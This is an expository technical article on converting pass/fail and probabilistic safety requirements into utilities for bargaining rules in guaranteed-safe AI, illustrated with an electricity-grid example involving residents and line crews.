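# Turning pass/fail and probabilistic safety requirements into utilities for bargaining

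## Requirements, verified policies and bargaining rules

Bargaining over safety requirements is a method for choosing how an automated system should behave when several groups depend on it and want different protections. Each group, or party, first states what it requires of the system, precisely enough for a computer to check. Engineers propose a few policies, which are complete rules for how the controller acts. A verifier, which is software that proves statements about a policy's behaviour, checks each policy against the requirements. A bargaining rule then uses one number per party for each policy to choose which policy to deploy.

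Economists built these rules for negotiations over money and goods, where such numbers are fairly easy to obtain. Safety requirements rarely come in that form. A trade union's demand for "no injuries" is a test that a year of operation passes or fails, and a regulator's demand for "at most one chance in a thousand" is a ceiling on a probability. Somebody has to choose a rule that turns a requirement and a policy into a party's utility. This rule is called a scale, or an encoding among engineers. The same bargaining rule can select different policies under two sensible scales.

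### The framework of guaranteed-safe AI

Choosing among verified policies is part of a wider research effort on AI with mathematical guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

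Their argument for this machinery starts from the weakness of testing. Testers can look for dangerous behaviour for months and miss it, and a record of safe operation supports a low failure rate only while conditions stay the same. For example, a self-driving car may cover a million miles without a human intervention, but that rate may no longer hold if other drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Engineers who use a world model must write such assumptions down.

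For an electricity grid, the world model would cover demand, weather, equipment failures and the work of the repair crews. Nobody has an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours without attaching probabilities to them, and that the verifier establish that the specification holds for each one. A bound on injuries would then hold whether or not the crews follow the manual, as long as the set includes the shortcuts they take. A harm probability calculated this way is a worst case over the set, so it may be well above the real frequency.

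The verifier can produce a proof that no run can break the specification, a certified bound on the probability that one does, or a weaker estimate that improves with more computing time. A run is one possible course of events under a given policy. All of these results are relative to the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy proven to satisfy its specification over n steps will do so in reality. With weekly steps over one year and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong in any given week, that comes to 0.999⁵², or about 0.95, even if the proof is flawless. This matters when comparing very small harm probabilities, because a certified figure of one in ten thousand can be far smaller than the chance that the model is wrong.

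Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself be evidence that good models are possible. It is hard to dispute that every strategy rests on assumptions, but making them explicit does not make the probability of any particular rare event accurate, and errors in such probabilities carry over into any bargain based on them.

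### Why one specification must serve several parties

A grid has one controller in charge at a time, so residents and line crews are subject to the same policy. The operator's choice of policy is therefore a joint decision for everyone the grid serves or endangers. Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. They also expect the framework to make agreement easier, because a party can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify in large part because each could verify what the others were doing. A certificate establishes what a policy does within the model, but it does not determine which of several certified policies to deploy.

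The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, took up the problem in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) warned that a recipe for making AI obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk that the specifications will not take account of everyone they affect. He therefore set aside a strand of work for social scientists, which included suggesting "quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML", meaning machine learning that pursues several goals and can still be certified by proof.

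ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals that followed in October 2024, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. It listed bargaining among its open problems and asked how best to handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". One possible solution it gave was to merge the parties' reach-avoid specifications (reach a goal while avoiding forbidden states on the way) into a single function that scores each run. Another was to explore the Pareto frontier, the set of policies on which no party can do better without another doing worse, and find the policy that a bargaining solution picks out. The first approach combines the parties' interests before comparing policies, while the second keeps them separate until a policy is chosen. ARIA left applicants to choose the bargaining rule and decide how to convert requirements into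 numbers.

ARIA funded six teams, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists one, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, that works directly on this problem. The project, "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach", uses social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It has since supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent.

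Dalrymple originally wanted the programme to build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that keeps another AI within agreed limits, and demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain, possibly electricity grids. He hoped that success would lead to a scientific consensus that such guarantees are feasible, and eventually to an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. In a November 2025 interview, which ARIA published as *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He thought many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team to build the machine-learning parts seemed much less valuable. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme.

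Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the revised plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis. She reports that the £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Grid balancing is no longer the starting point but remains on her list of uses. The programme ends in 2027.

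Ammann still asks for "quantitative bargaining solutions", now explicitly as a way to aggregate preferences about acceptable risk, including when information about those preferences is partial or uncertain. She argues that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will have to examine those carefully. A scale that turns a requirement such as "no injuries" into a utility is one of those assumptions.

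### Three kinds of requirement

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a specification for a self-driving car as a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, each written in whatever formalism suits it. The rules can include logical properties, bounds on probabilities and cost functions. A party producing a utility needs to treat each of these differently.

The simplest requirement is a property that each run either has or lacks, such as "no blackout longer than the agreed number of hours during the year". Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens always, eventually or before something else. The probability that a run under a given policy has the property is the policy's satisfaction probability, and one minus it is the harm probability. For a party that cares only whether its property holds, the satisfaction probability can serve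 as the utility.

A probability limit, by contrast, applies to the policy as a whole. It might require, for example, that the chance of a long blackout this year not exceed one in a hundred. No single run can satisfy or violate it, and a year without a long blackout would be likely even if the true chance were one in ten. Both versions of the ARIA thesis use this form, but they limit the probability of harm relative to what would have happened had the AI done nothing, so a storm that would have cut the power anyway does not count against the controller. Limits can also vary with severity. ARIA's call mentions societal risk curves, familiar from nuclear energy and aviation, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A requirement of this sort allows small accidents more often than large ones.

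Some quantities measure how bad a run is, such as hours without power, the number of injured workers or the cost of repairs. A party may want the average to be low or the worst cases to be bearable. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such measures in a specification only if they are bounded, because a system should be able to satisfy a specification completely and then stop optimising.

Suppose a crew's union asks for an injury probability of at most 0.05, and one policy offers 0.04 while another offers 0.01. Both policies satisfy the requirement, but a bargaining rule also depends on whether the union would give something up to move from the first to the second. The requirement doesn't specify this, so whoever chooses the utility scale decides it.

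### Utilities, gains and the rules

A bargaining rule takes cardinal utilities as input. These are numerical scores whose differences are meaningful as well as their order. For example, if a party is indifferent between policy Y for certain and a coin toss between policies X and Z, then the utility of Y is exactly halfway between the utilities of X and Z. A ranking of X above Y and Y above Z would show only that Y's utility is somewhere between the other two.

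Bargaining also requires a fallback, or disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties do not agree. A party's gain from a policy is its utility from the policy minus its utility from the fallback. When outcomes are measured as costs, as with harm, the gain is the cost of the fallback minus the cost of the policy. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) uses this form, with costs for each agent and a penalty that each would bear if the talks failed. The choice of fallback affects every gain, so it needs its own justification.

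The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four conditions that the rule satisfies. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative helps one party without hurting another. Parties in identical positions must receive the same. Changing the units of a party's utility must not affect the outcome. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. Nash proved that only his rule satisfies all four when parties may also agree on a lottery over the available options.

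The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces the last condition with the requirement that a party not end up worse off when new options raise what it can get at each level of the other party's gain, without changing the other's best possible gain. The Nash rule can violate this requirement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the best option that gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Two simpler rules are also common. The utilitarian rule selects the policy with the largest sum of utilities, and the egalitarian rule selects the policy that makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Both compare one party's units directly with another's, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid.

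*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates how much utilities matter with an example in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. One is risk-neutral and values a share x at x. The other is risk-averse and values the remaining share, 1 − x, at its square root. The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives the first person two thirds of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets x equal to √(1 − x), which gives the first person about 0.618. If both people valued their shares proportionally, either rule would split the pie in half, so under the Nash rule the risk-averse person loses a sixth of the pie because of the curved utility. A party that scores its safety requirement on a curved scale could likewise lose or gain in bargaining.

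A verifier checks particular policies one at a time, and so the parties usually face a short list and no continuous range like the pie. On a short list there may be no policy that gives every party exactly the same fraction. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then takes the following form:

1. For each party, find the largest gain it gets from any policy on the list that leaves nobody below the fallback.
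2. Divide the party's gain from each policy by that figure, which gives a normalised gain of at most 1.
3. For each policy, note the smaller of the two parties' normalised gains (the smallest, if there are more than two parties).
4. Choose the policy for which this number is largest.

The table works this out for three policies with invented gains.

| Policy | First party's gain | Second party's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain | Smaller normalised gain |
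|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| R | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 |

The largest gains on the list are 10 for the first party and 5 for the second, so policy P, for example, has normalised gains of 8/10 and 3/5. The utilitarian rule selects R, the Nash and egalitarian rules select Q, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects P. Suppose the verifier had run out of time before it reached R. The first party's largest gain would drop to 8, and Q's smaller normalised gain would rise to 5/8, or 0.625. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice would then move from P to Q, even though nobody was going to deploy R, while the Nash choice would stay at Q. Whether this counts against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on whether a party's largest available gain is a fair measure of its claims. In practice, whoever decides which policies go to the verifier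 can also influence the outcome.

Another argument for the Nash rule is that when two parties take turns making offers and lose something from delay, the split they reach approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also describes this standard result. It is a good reason to expect the Nash solution from actual bargaining, but a weaker reason for a regulator to impose it by formula on residents and line crews who never negotiate with each other.

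The Nash rule also differs from the run-scoring function in ARIA's call because it uses a product. A run-scoring function values each policy by its average score over runs. The Nash rule multiplies the parties' averages, and in general no fixed score for single runs reproduces that product. Merging requirements into one score and bargaining over policies are therefore different procedures, even when both start from the same specifications.

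*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids cardinal utilities when choosing one collective policy for several people with different reward functions. It derives each person's ranking from volumes within the space of everything a policy could do, then applies voting methods to those rankings. This removes the need to choose a utility scale, but the method relies on that whole space, and a list of three verified policies has no volume.

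### An electricity grid over one year

Suppose a controller runs an electricity grid for one year, and two parties have requirements for it. Residents require that there be no long blackout during the year. The line crews, who repair cables in bad weather, require that none of them be injured. Each run either meets or fails each requirement. The verifier has checked three policies, A, B and C, and the fallback is the system now in use. All the figures are invented and, for simplicity, represent the true harm probabilities.

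| Policy | Chance of a long blackout (residents) | Chance of an injury (crews) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| Present system (fallback) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The conflict can be pictured as a choice about when to send crews out. A controller that dispatches them at the height of a storm restores power sooner but exposes more workers to danger. Both parties do better under any of the three policies than under the present system, so each has a reason to reach an agreement. But residents rank C first, then A, then B, and crews rank them in the reverse order. No policy is better than another for both sides, so Pareto-optimality rules out none of them.

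Joining the two requirements into one, "no long blackout and no injury", and deploying the policy most likely to satisfy it treats a year with a blackout and a year with an injury as equally bad, which neither party agreed to. By this measure, no policy does better than B. The chance that at least one of the two harms happens is at most 0.06 under B, at least 0.06 under A and at least 0.08 under C. These are bounds because the table does not show how often the two harms fall in the same year.

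If the parties are to keep separate utilities, each needs a scale, and the choice affects which reductions in risk count for more. In the residents' column, the harm probability falls by 0.02 from B to A and by a further 0.0099 from A to C. Measured in plain probability, the first step is worth about twice as much as the second. A safety engineer who counts in factors of ten would value the second step more, because it cuts the risk to a hundredth of its previous level, while the first cuts it to a third. The crews' figures differ by much smaller ratios, so a scale built on factors of ten changes their side of the bargain far less. Both scales are reasonable and in ordinary use, and each of the three policies wins under some defensible pairing of a scale with the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

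## Using the probability of meeting a requirement as the utility

The simplest utility for a pass/fail requirement is the probability of meeting it, which is 0.97 for both residents and crews under policy B. This choice follows from a standard theorem about decisions under uncertainty, so a party that objects to it can check which of the theorem's premises it rejects.

### The argument

A policy and a world model together determine a lottery over runs, meaning that each possible run gets a probability. The argument has four premises:

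1. The party judges a policy only by the probabilities of its runs.
2. It regards all runs that meet its requirement as equally good.
3. It regards all runs that violate the requirement as equally bad, and worse than any run that meets it.
4. Its preferences over lotteries obey the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

The completeness axiom requires that the party can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Independence requires that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same odds. Continuity requires that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it is indifferent between Y and some lottery between X and Z.

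*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a linear utility function represents them. Linear means that the utility of a draw is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) use the same framework in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* to value random choices among AI deployments, and note that reinforcement learning and game theory also rely on it.

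Let u be any linear utility function for the party. By premises 2 and 3, u has one value c on every compliant run and a lower value v on every violating run. A policy that meets the requirement with probability p then has utility pc + (1 − p)v, which equals v + (c − v)p. Since c − v is positive, u is a positive multiple of p plus a constant. Setting c = 1 and v = 0 gives p itself.

This result determines how a party values lotteries over policies as well as how it ranks the policies themselves. A party that prefers less harm ranks policies the same way by harm probability or by its logarithm, but the two scales value lotteries differently. A coin toss between A and C gives residents a blackout chance of 0.00505. If all blackout years are alike to them, they must be indifferent between that toss and a single policy with the same blackout chance. A logarithmic scale would instead equate the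 toss with a policy that has a blackout chance of 0.001, which is much safer than the toss.

### Parties that reject a premise

Premise 3 fails for anyone who cares how many workers are injured. A year with one injured worker and a year with a hundred both score zero, so a union using this scale would prefer a 0.029 chance of a hundred injuries to a 0.03 chance of one. A controller that maximised the score would also gain nothing by protecting the crews after the first injury of the year.

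*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) has a similar example, a robot museum guide that should stay out of an office. Entering the office once is better than entering it repeatedly, so the paper grades how far a system complies with a rule it cannot fully keep. The union could similarly split its requirement into twelve, one for each month, or replace the yes/no test with a count of injuries.

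The test's result also doesn't depend on when a breach happens. For injuries that seems right, since one in December is no better than one in January. But some parties may care less about late breaches. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a temporal logic with discounting, which makes the score depend on timing. The paper justifies discounting mainly on technical grounds. Small errors in the model's probabilities have little effect on a discounted score, which makes it possible to learn good policies with guarantees. This helps the engineer, but a party that cares equally about early and late breaches should not accept discounting for that reason.

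Premise 2 fails for a party that also wants the system to perform well. Suppose that C adds £40 to each household's yearly bill compared with A, and that a household would pay £2,000 to avoid a long blackout that was otherwise certain (both figures are invented). Moving from A to C lowers the blackout chance by 0.0099, which is worth £19.80 to the household. This is less than the £40 increase, so the household prefers A. Its preferences still obey the axioms, but its utility is the satisfaction probability times £2,000, minus the bill, so calculating it requires an estimate of the £2,000.

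Another approach keeps performance and safety separate. The algorithm in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) maximises a reward representing the agent's mission, but only over policies that satisfy a probability constraint representing a norm. The paper cites results showing that a single numerical reward cannot capture some common goals. This approach suits a party with a fixed limit, though that party's utility has to be handled separately.

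A party that refuses to trade safety for anything violates the continuity axiom. Suppose the crews always prefer a lower injury risk and consider pay only when the risk is equal. Continuity requires some chance of injury, perhaps one in a billion, at which they would be indifferent between low pay in a safe year and high pay with that chance of injury. If they reject every such chance, no linear utility function represents their preferences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* studies decision problems of this type, with objectives in strict order of priority. The Nash rule can't use such an order because it multiplies one number per party.

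Crews who care only about injuries do not have this difficulty, however strongly they feel. They always prefer the lower chance of injury, so their utility is still the satisfaction probability. But if they reject any policy with a positive chance of injury, they reject A, B, C and the present system, and there is nothing to bargain over.

Fairness can conflict with independence. A union might prefer drawing lots for who goes out in a storm to sending the same crew every time, even if the chance that somebody gets hurt is the same. But if an injury to either crew is equally bad, independence implies that drawing lots is as good as always sending the same crew. Such a union needs a requirement about how the controller assigns the work, in addition to the one about injuries.

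### Writing the requirement down and computing its probability

Computing a satisfaction probability requires a formula and a model. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common form of temporal logic, describes a run by the labels that hold at each step, such as "injury" or "outage". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines the LTL operators and takes a policy's value to be the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

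The operator □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and ¬ means "not". The crews' requirement is the formula □ ¬injury, which a run satisfies if no step has the label "injury". The formula ◇ restored holds if power comes back at some step. Combining the operators gives □(outage → ◇ restored), which holds if every outage eventually ends. Residents want something stronger, since "eventually" sets no time limit. An engineer would replace ◇ with a version that has a deadline, such as "within eight hours".

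The model is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes how software systematically explores such a model and calculates the probability of reaching a given set of states. The same method handles "always" requirements, because a run satisfies □ ¬injury exactly when it never reaches an injury.

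The calculation works backwards from the injury. Let x_k(s) be the probability of an injury within k weeks, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is the injury state, and x_0(s) is 0 for every other state. For larger k, x_k(s) is the average of x_{k−1} over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. Suppose that a calm week is followed by a storm week with probability 0.1 and by another calm week otherwise. A storm week leads to an injury with probability 0.02 and otherwise to a calm week. These invented figures give the following:

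| Weeks ahead | Injury chance from a calm week | Injury chance from a storm week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.02196 |
| 52 | 0.089 | 0.106 |

A year that starts calm therefore satisfies the crews' formula with probability about 0.911. If the policy has not been fixed, the software can find the safest one by choosing the action with the lowest value in each state. Parker gives the calculation for a game in which an opponent picks the worst action in some states. The same method can handle a world model that lists the crews' possible actions without assigning them probabilities.

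Checking the residents' deadline takes one more step, because the model's state does not record how long the power has been off. The checker adds a small automaton, here an hourly counter that runs from zero to eight and then to "failed". The checker then pairs every grid state with every counter state and calculates the probability of reaching "failed". *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) calls reaching a set of states the "core computational primitive" behind all LTL requirements. The pairing makes the model up to ten times larger, and Parker names scaling to large systems as a perennial problem for model checking.

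### Why a discounted reward is no substitute

Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Training already gives each policy a score, usually a discounted one, in which later rewards count for less. This score would be convenient to use as the utility, but it can rank a policy above one that is more likely to meet the requirement.

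With a penalty of 1 for the first injury and a discount factor of 0.95 per week, a policy with a 0.02 chance of injury in week 1 has an expected discounted penalty of 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.019. A policy with a 0.10 chance in week 50 has one of 0.10 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.0077. The second policy therefore scores better, although it is five times as likely to injure someone. A factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but for any factor below 1, a long enough delay would bring the problem back.

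Alur and colleagues prove, much more generally, that no method can translate every LTL formula into a discounted reward on the same model so that the best policies for the reward are also best for the formula whatever the transition probabilities are. This holds even if the reward can depend on the run's history. They also study translations that may alter the model. For "always safe" and "eventually reach" requirements, they prove that none of these translations guarantees that a nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward is nearly optimal for the requirement.

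One problem is that a small change in risk can sharply change the probability of meeting an "always" requirement. A policy with no weekly chance of injury satisfies □ ¬injury over an endless run with probability 1, but a one-in-a-million chance every week reduces that probability to 0. Alur and colleagues show that, as a result, no learning algorithm can have a general bound on the number of trials it needs to get close to the best policy for such requirements. They report that concurrent work by Yang, Littman and Carbin, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), extends this to every LTL objective that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps.

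A one-year requirement avoids this difficulty because its outcome is known after 52 weeks. If the chance of an injury is one in a million per week, the year is free of injuries with probability of about 0.99995, so a small error in the model has a small effect. An undiscounted reward of 1 at the end of each compliant year has an expected value equal to the satisfaction probability. For endless runs, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* describes newer methods that learn from long-run average rewards and approach the best policy in the limit. Whichever training method is used, the parties should bargain using the verifier's probability rather than the training score.

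### Uncertain targets and lottery tickets

The satisfaction probability also works as a utility for some requirements whose limit is uncertain. Suppose a resident depends on a medical device whose backup battery lasts 4 hours with probability 0.2, 8 hours with probability 0.5 and 24 hours with probability 0.3. A 6-hour outage is then harmless with probability 0.8, and a 10-hour outage with probability 0.3. If these two probabilities are the utilities of the outages, the expected utility of a policy equals the probability that the battery outlasts the outage.

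Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that any bounded, increasing utility function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, can be read as the probability of meeting a random target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) developed this into a method in *Decision Analysis Using Targets Instead of Utility Functions*. With their method, a party with graded preferences can use the same scale as a party with a pass/fail test. However, the target has to be statistically independent of the outcome. If batteries drain faster in the cold weather that also causes long outages, the sum above gives the wrong answer.

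*Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1979) describes an experiment designed to make each person's utility their probability of winning. Two people bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. Each person's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a private prize, and without an agreement neither won anything. Each could only win or lose, so the chance of winning served as the utility whatever a person's attitude to monetary risk. If one person's share is p, the Nash rule maximises p(1 − p), which gives each person half the tickets even if one prize is much larger than the other.

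People who knew only their own prize mostly agreed on something close to that. When both people knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. This matters for safety because the probability of avoiding harm does not measure how bad the harm is. A blackout may spoil food and an injury may end a career, but scaling up the crews' utilities to reflect this would not change the Nash choice. Parties who think the size of the stakes should count disagree with the bargaining rule itself, and changing the units will not resolve that disagreement.

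### A party with several requirements

The crews may have a second requirement, for example that no shift exceed sixteen hours. Their utility could then be the probability that a run meets both requirements, or a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each. Both are legitimate expected utilities, but the first gives no value to a run that meets only one requirement, while the second gives it the weight of the requirement it meets.

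A run that meets both requirements scores 1, and a run that meets neither scores 0. The crews must choose a score a for runs that meet only the injury requirement and a score b for runs that meet only the shift requirement. Their utility is the probability of meeting both requirements, plus a times the probability of meeting only the injury requirement, plus b times the probability of meeting only the shift requirement. Joining the requirements with "and" sets a and b to 0, so meeting only one counts the same as meeting neither. A weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each requirement has a + b = 1.

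Two policies can both meet each of two requirements with probability 0.9 and still differ in how often they meet the two together. The probability of meeting both requirements is 0.9 if the breaches always fall in the same years and 0.8 if they never do. Any weighted sum of the separate probabilities rates the policies equally, but crews who want both requirements met prefer the policy with overlapping breaches. The verifier therefore has to check the combined formula. With several parties, it must also work out which combinations of probabilities are achievable together.

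Changing the weights in a formula cannot always produce the ranking a party wants. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, study weighted signal temporal logic, which gives each run a numerical score that depends on adjustable weights. They ask whether changing the weights can produce every possible ranking of a given set of runs. In a robot navigation task, a practical formula could not do so for a set of similar runs. They also find that formulas that accept exactly the same runs can differ in the rankings they can express. A party's lawyers might therefore treat two wordings of a requirement as interchangeable even though only one can represent the party's preferences.

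ARIA's call for proposals suggests merging the parties' requirements into one score. Two of the works it cites for this idea, one by Leahy, Mann and Serlin and one by Watanabe, support it only in part.

In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) score runs using penalties. An ordinary step incurs a small penalty, entering an undesired region incurs a large multiple of that, and worse failures incur further multiples. With a large enough multiplier, an agent will take any available detour to avoid an undesired region. To combine two tasks without further training, they use the smaller of the tasks' values for "and" and the larger for "or".

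Their proofs assume that every action has one certain result, although they expect the method to work more widely in practice. The strict priority weakens when results are uncertain. If the penalty for entering a region equals that of 100 steps, a shortcut with a 0.005 chance of entering it adds an expected penalty of only half a step, so an agent will take it to save one step. Taking the smaller value is also wrong for probabilities, because two requirements that each hold with probability 0.9 may both hold with a probability as low as 0.8. All the tasks in the paper come from a single designer, so none of them involves weighing one person's harm against another's.

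Watanabe (2024), in *Pareto Fronts for Compositionally Solving String Diagrams of Parity Games*, solves large parity games by solving pieces and joining the results. A parity game is a two-player game on a graph with numbered edges, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that recurs forever is even. Trade-offs appear because a single overall goal turns into several local goals within each piece, and Watanabe distinguishes this from having several parity goals. The method might help a verifier with a large grid model, but it does not give runs a graded score or combine the wishes of several parties.

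### The grid on the plain probability scale

For example, the residents' gain from A on this scale is 0.10 − 0.01. The last column gives the probability that both requirements are met, assuming blackouts and injuries are independent.

| Policy | Residents' gain | Crews' gain | Product of gains | Both requirements hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0036 | 0.931 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0049 | 0.941 |
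| C | 0.0999 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.920 |

The Nash rule selects B. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules also select B, since it has the largest sum of gains (0.14) and the largest minimum gain (0.07). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects B too, because its smaller normalised gain is about 0.70, compared with 0.57 for A and 0.29 for C. If the parties may also agree on lotteries over the three policies, the Nash rule still selects B with certainty, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery that gives B a probability of about 0.52 and A about 0.48.

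B also has the highest chance of meeting both requirements. Meeting one is probably not independent of meeting the other, because storms cause both blackouts and injuries, but the earlier bounds show that neither A nor C can have a higher chance than B even so.

C does badly because its very low blackout risk adds little utility on this scale. Moving from A to C raises the residents' gain by only 11 per cent but halves the crews' gain.

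## Working out what is achievable together and setting the fallback

Residents and crews have so far chosen among three policies that the engineers proposed. The verifier's model of the grid allows far more policies, and one of them might be better than B for both parties. Multi-objective model checking finds every combination of satisfaction probabilities that some policy in the model achieves. The parties also have to agree on the fallback, because changing it can change the winner even if the policies and the scale stay the same.

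### Computing the combinations

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows how to do this for any number of temporal-logic requirements. In the paper, a combination of probabilities is achievable if some policy meets each requirement with at least the stated probability. On the grid, policy B makes 0.97 for residents together with 0.97 for crews achievable, along with any combination that is lower for both.

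Their example is a model in which a controller picks one of three actions. The first reaches goal P₁ with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal P₂. The second reaches P₂ with probability 0.8 and never reaches P₁. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. By choosing among the actions with suitable probabilities, the controller can achieve any weighted average of (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), so the Pareto frontier is two line segments that meet at (0.5, 0.5).

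For the grid, the procedure has five steps:

1. Combine the grid model with an automaton for each requirement, such as the hourly blackout counter, so that every state also records whether a harm has already happened.
2. Express each requirement as a set of end states. After 52 weeks a run has had no harm, a blackout only, an injury only, or both. Residents' end states are "no harm" and "injury only", and crews' are "no harm" and "blackout only".
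3. Remove the states from which no run can meet either requirement. Runs that enter them count as failures for both parties.
4. For each remaining state v and action γ, introduce an unknown y(v,γ), the expected number of times the controller takes action γ in state v. None of these can be negative.
5. Require that the flow out of each state, minus the flow into it, equal the probability α(v) that the run starts there.

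With p(v′,γ′,v) as the probability that action γ′ leads from v′ to v, the equation in the last step is

Σ_γ y(v,γ) − Σ_{v′,γ′} p(v′,γ′,v) y(v′,γ′) = α(v).

A party's satisfaction probability is the total flow into its end states. This total and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so a standard linear-programming solver can decide whether a given combination of satisfaction probabilities is achievable. The solution also yields a policy. If the flow is 0.02 for sending crews out in some state and 0.03 for holding them back, the policy sends them out with probability 0.4 in that state.

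Etessami and colleagues prove that no policy can do better by using more of the run's history than these enlarged states record. If one did, there would be weights for the parties under which it achieved a higher weighted sum of probabilities than any policy that uses only the current state. But by a standard result, for any weights, a policy that uses only the current state can achieve the maximum sum.

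The running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. For LTL formulas, it can also grow doubly exponentially with their length, but the same is true for a single formula.

### Why the set is convex

The achievable set is convex, meaning the straight line between any two achievable combinations also lies in the set. To reach a point on that line, the operator can draw one of the two policies that achieve those combinations at random and follow it all year. Each party's satisfaction probability is then the average of its probabilities under the two policies, weighted by the probability of drawing each.

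The set has flat sides and corners. Etessami and colleagues construct models with two requirements in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so listing them all can take too long. But an approximate frontier can be computed in reasonable time. For every achievable combination, an approximation with tolerance ε contains one that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of it for every party.

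This tolerance applies to the probability of success, so it can ignore large differences in the risk of rare harms. With ε = 0.01, a satisfaction probability of 0.99 counts as close enough to 0.9999, because 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999. These are the residents' probabilities under A and C, whose blackout risks differ by a factor of 100. Engineers who use an approximate frontier for safety requirements need a much smaller ε.

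### Why the best policies may need memory and chance

A controller that maximises the probability of satisfying one requirement does not need to randomise, but with several requirements it may need both randomisation and memory of what has happened.

Memory matters on the grid because one long blackout fails the residents' requirement for the whole year. A controller that remembers the blackout can hold the crews back in every later storm that year, which lowers the injury risk without lowering the residents' score. Residents who object could score the number of blackouts instead, just as the union could score the number of injuries.

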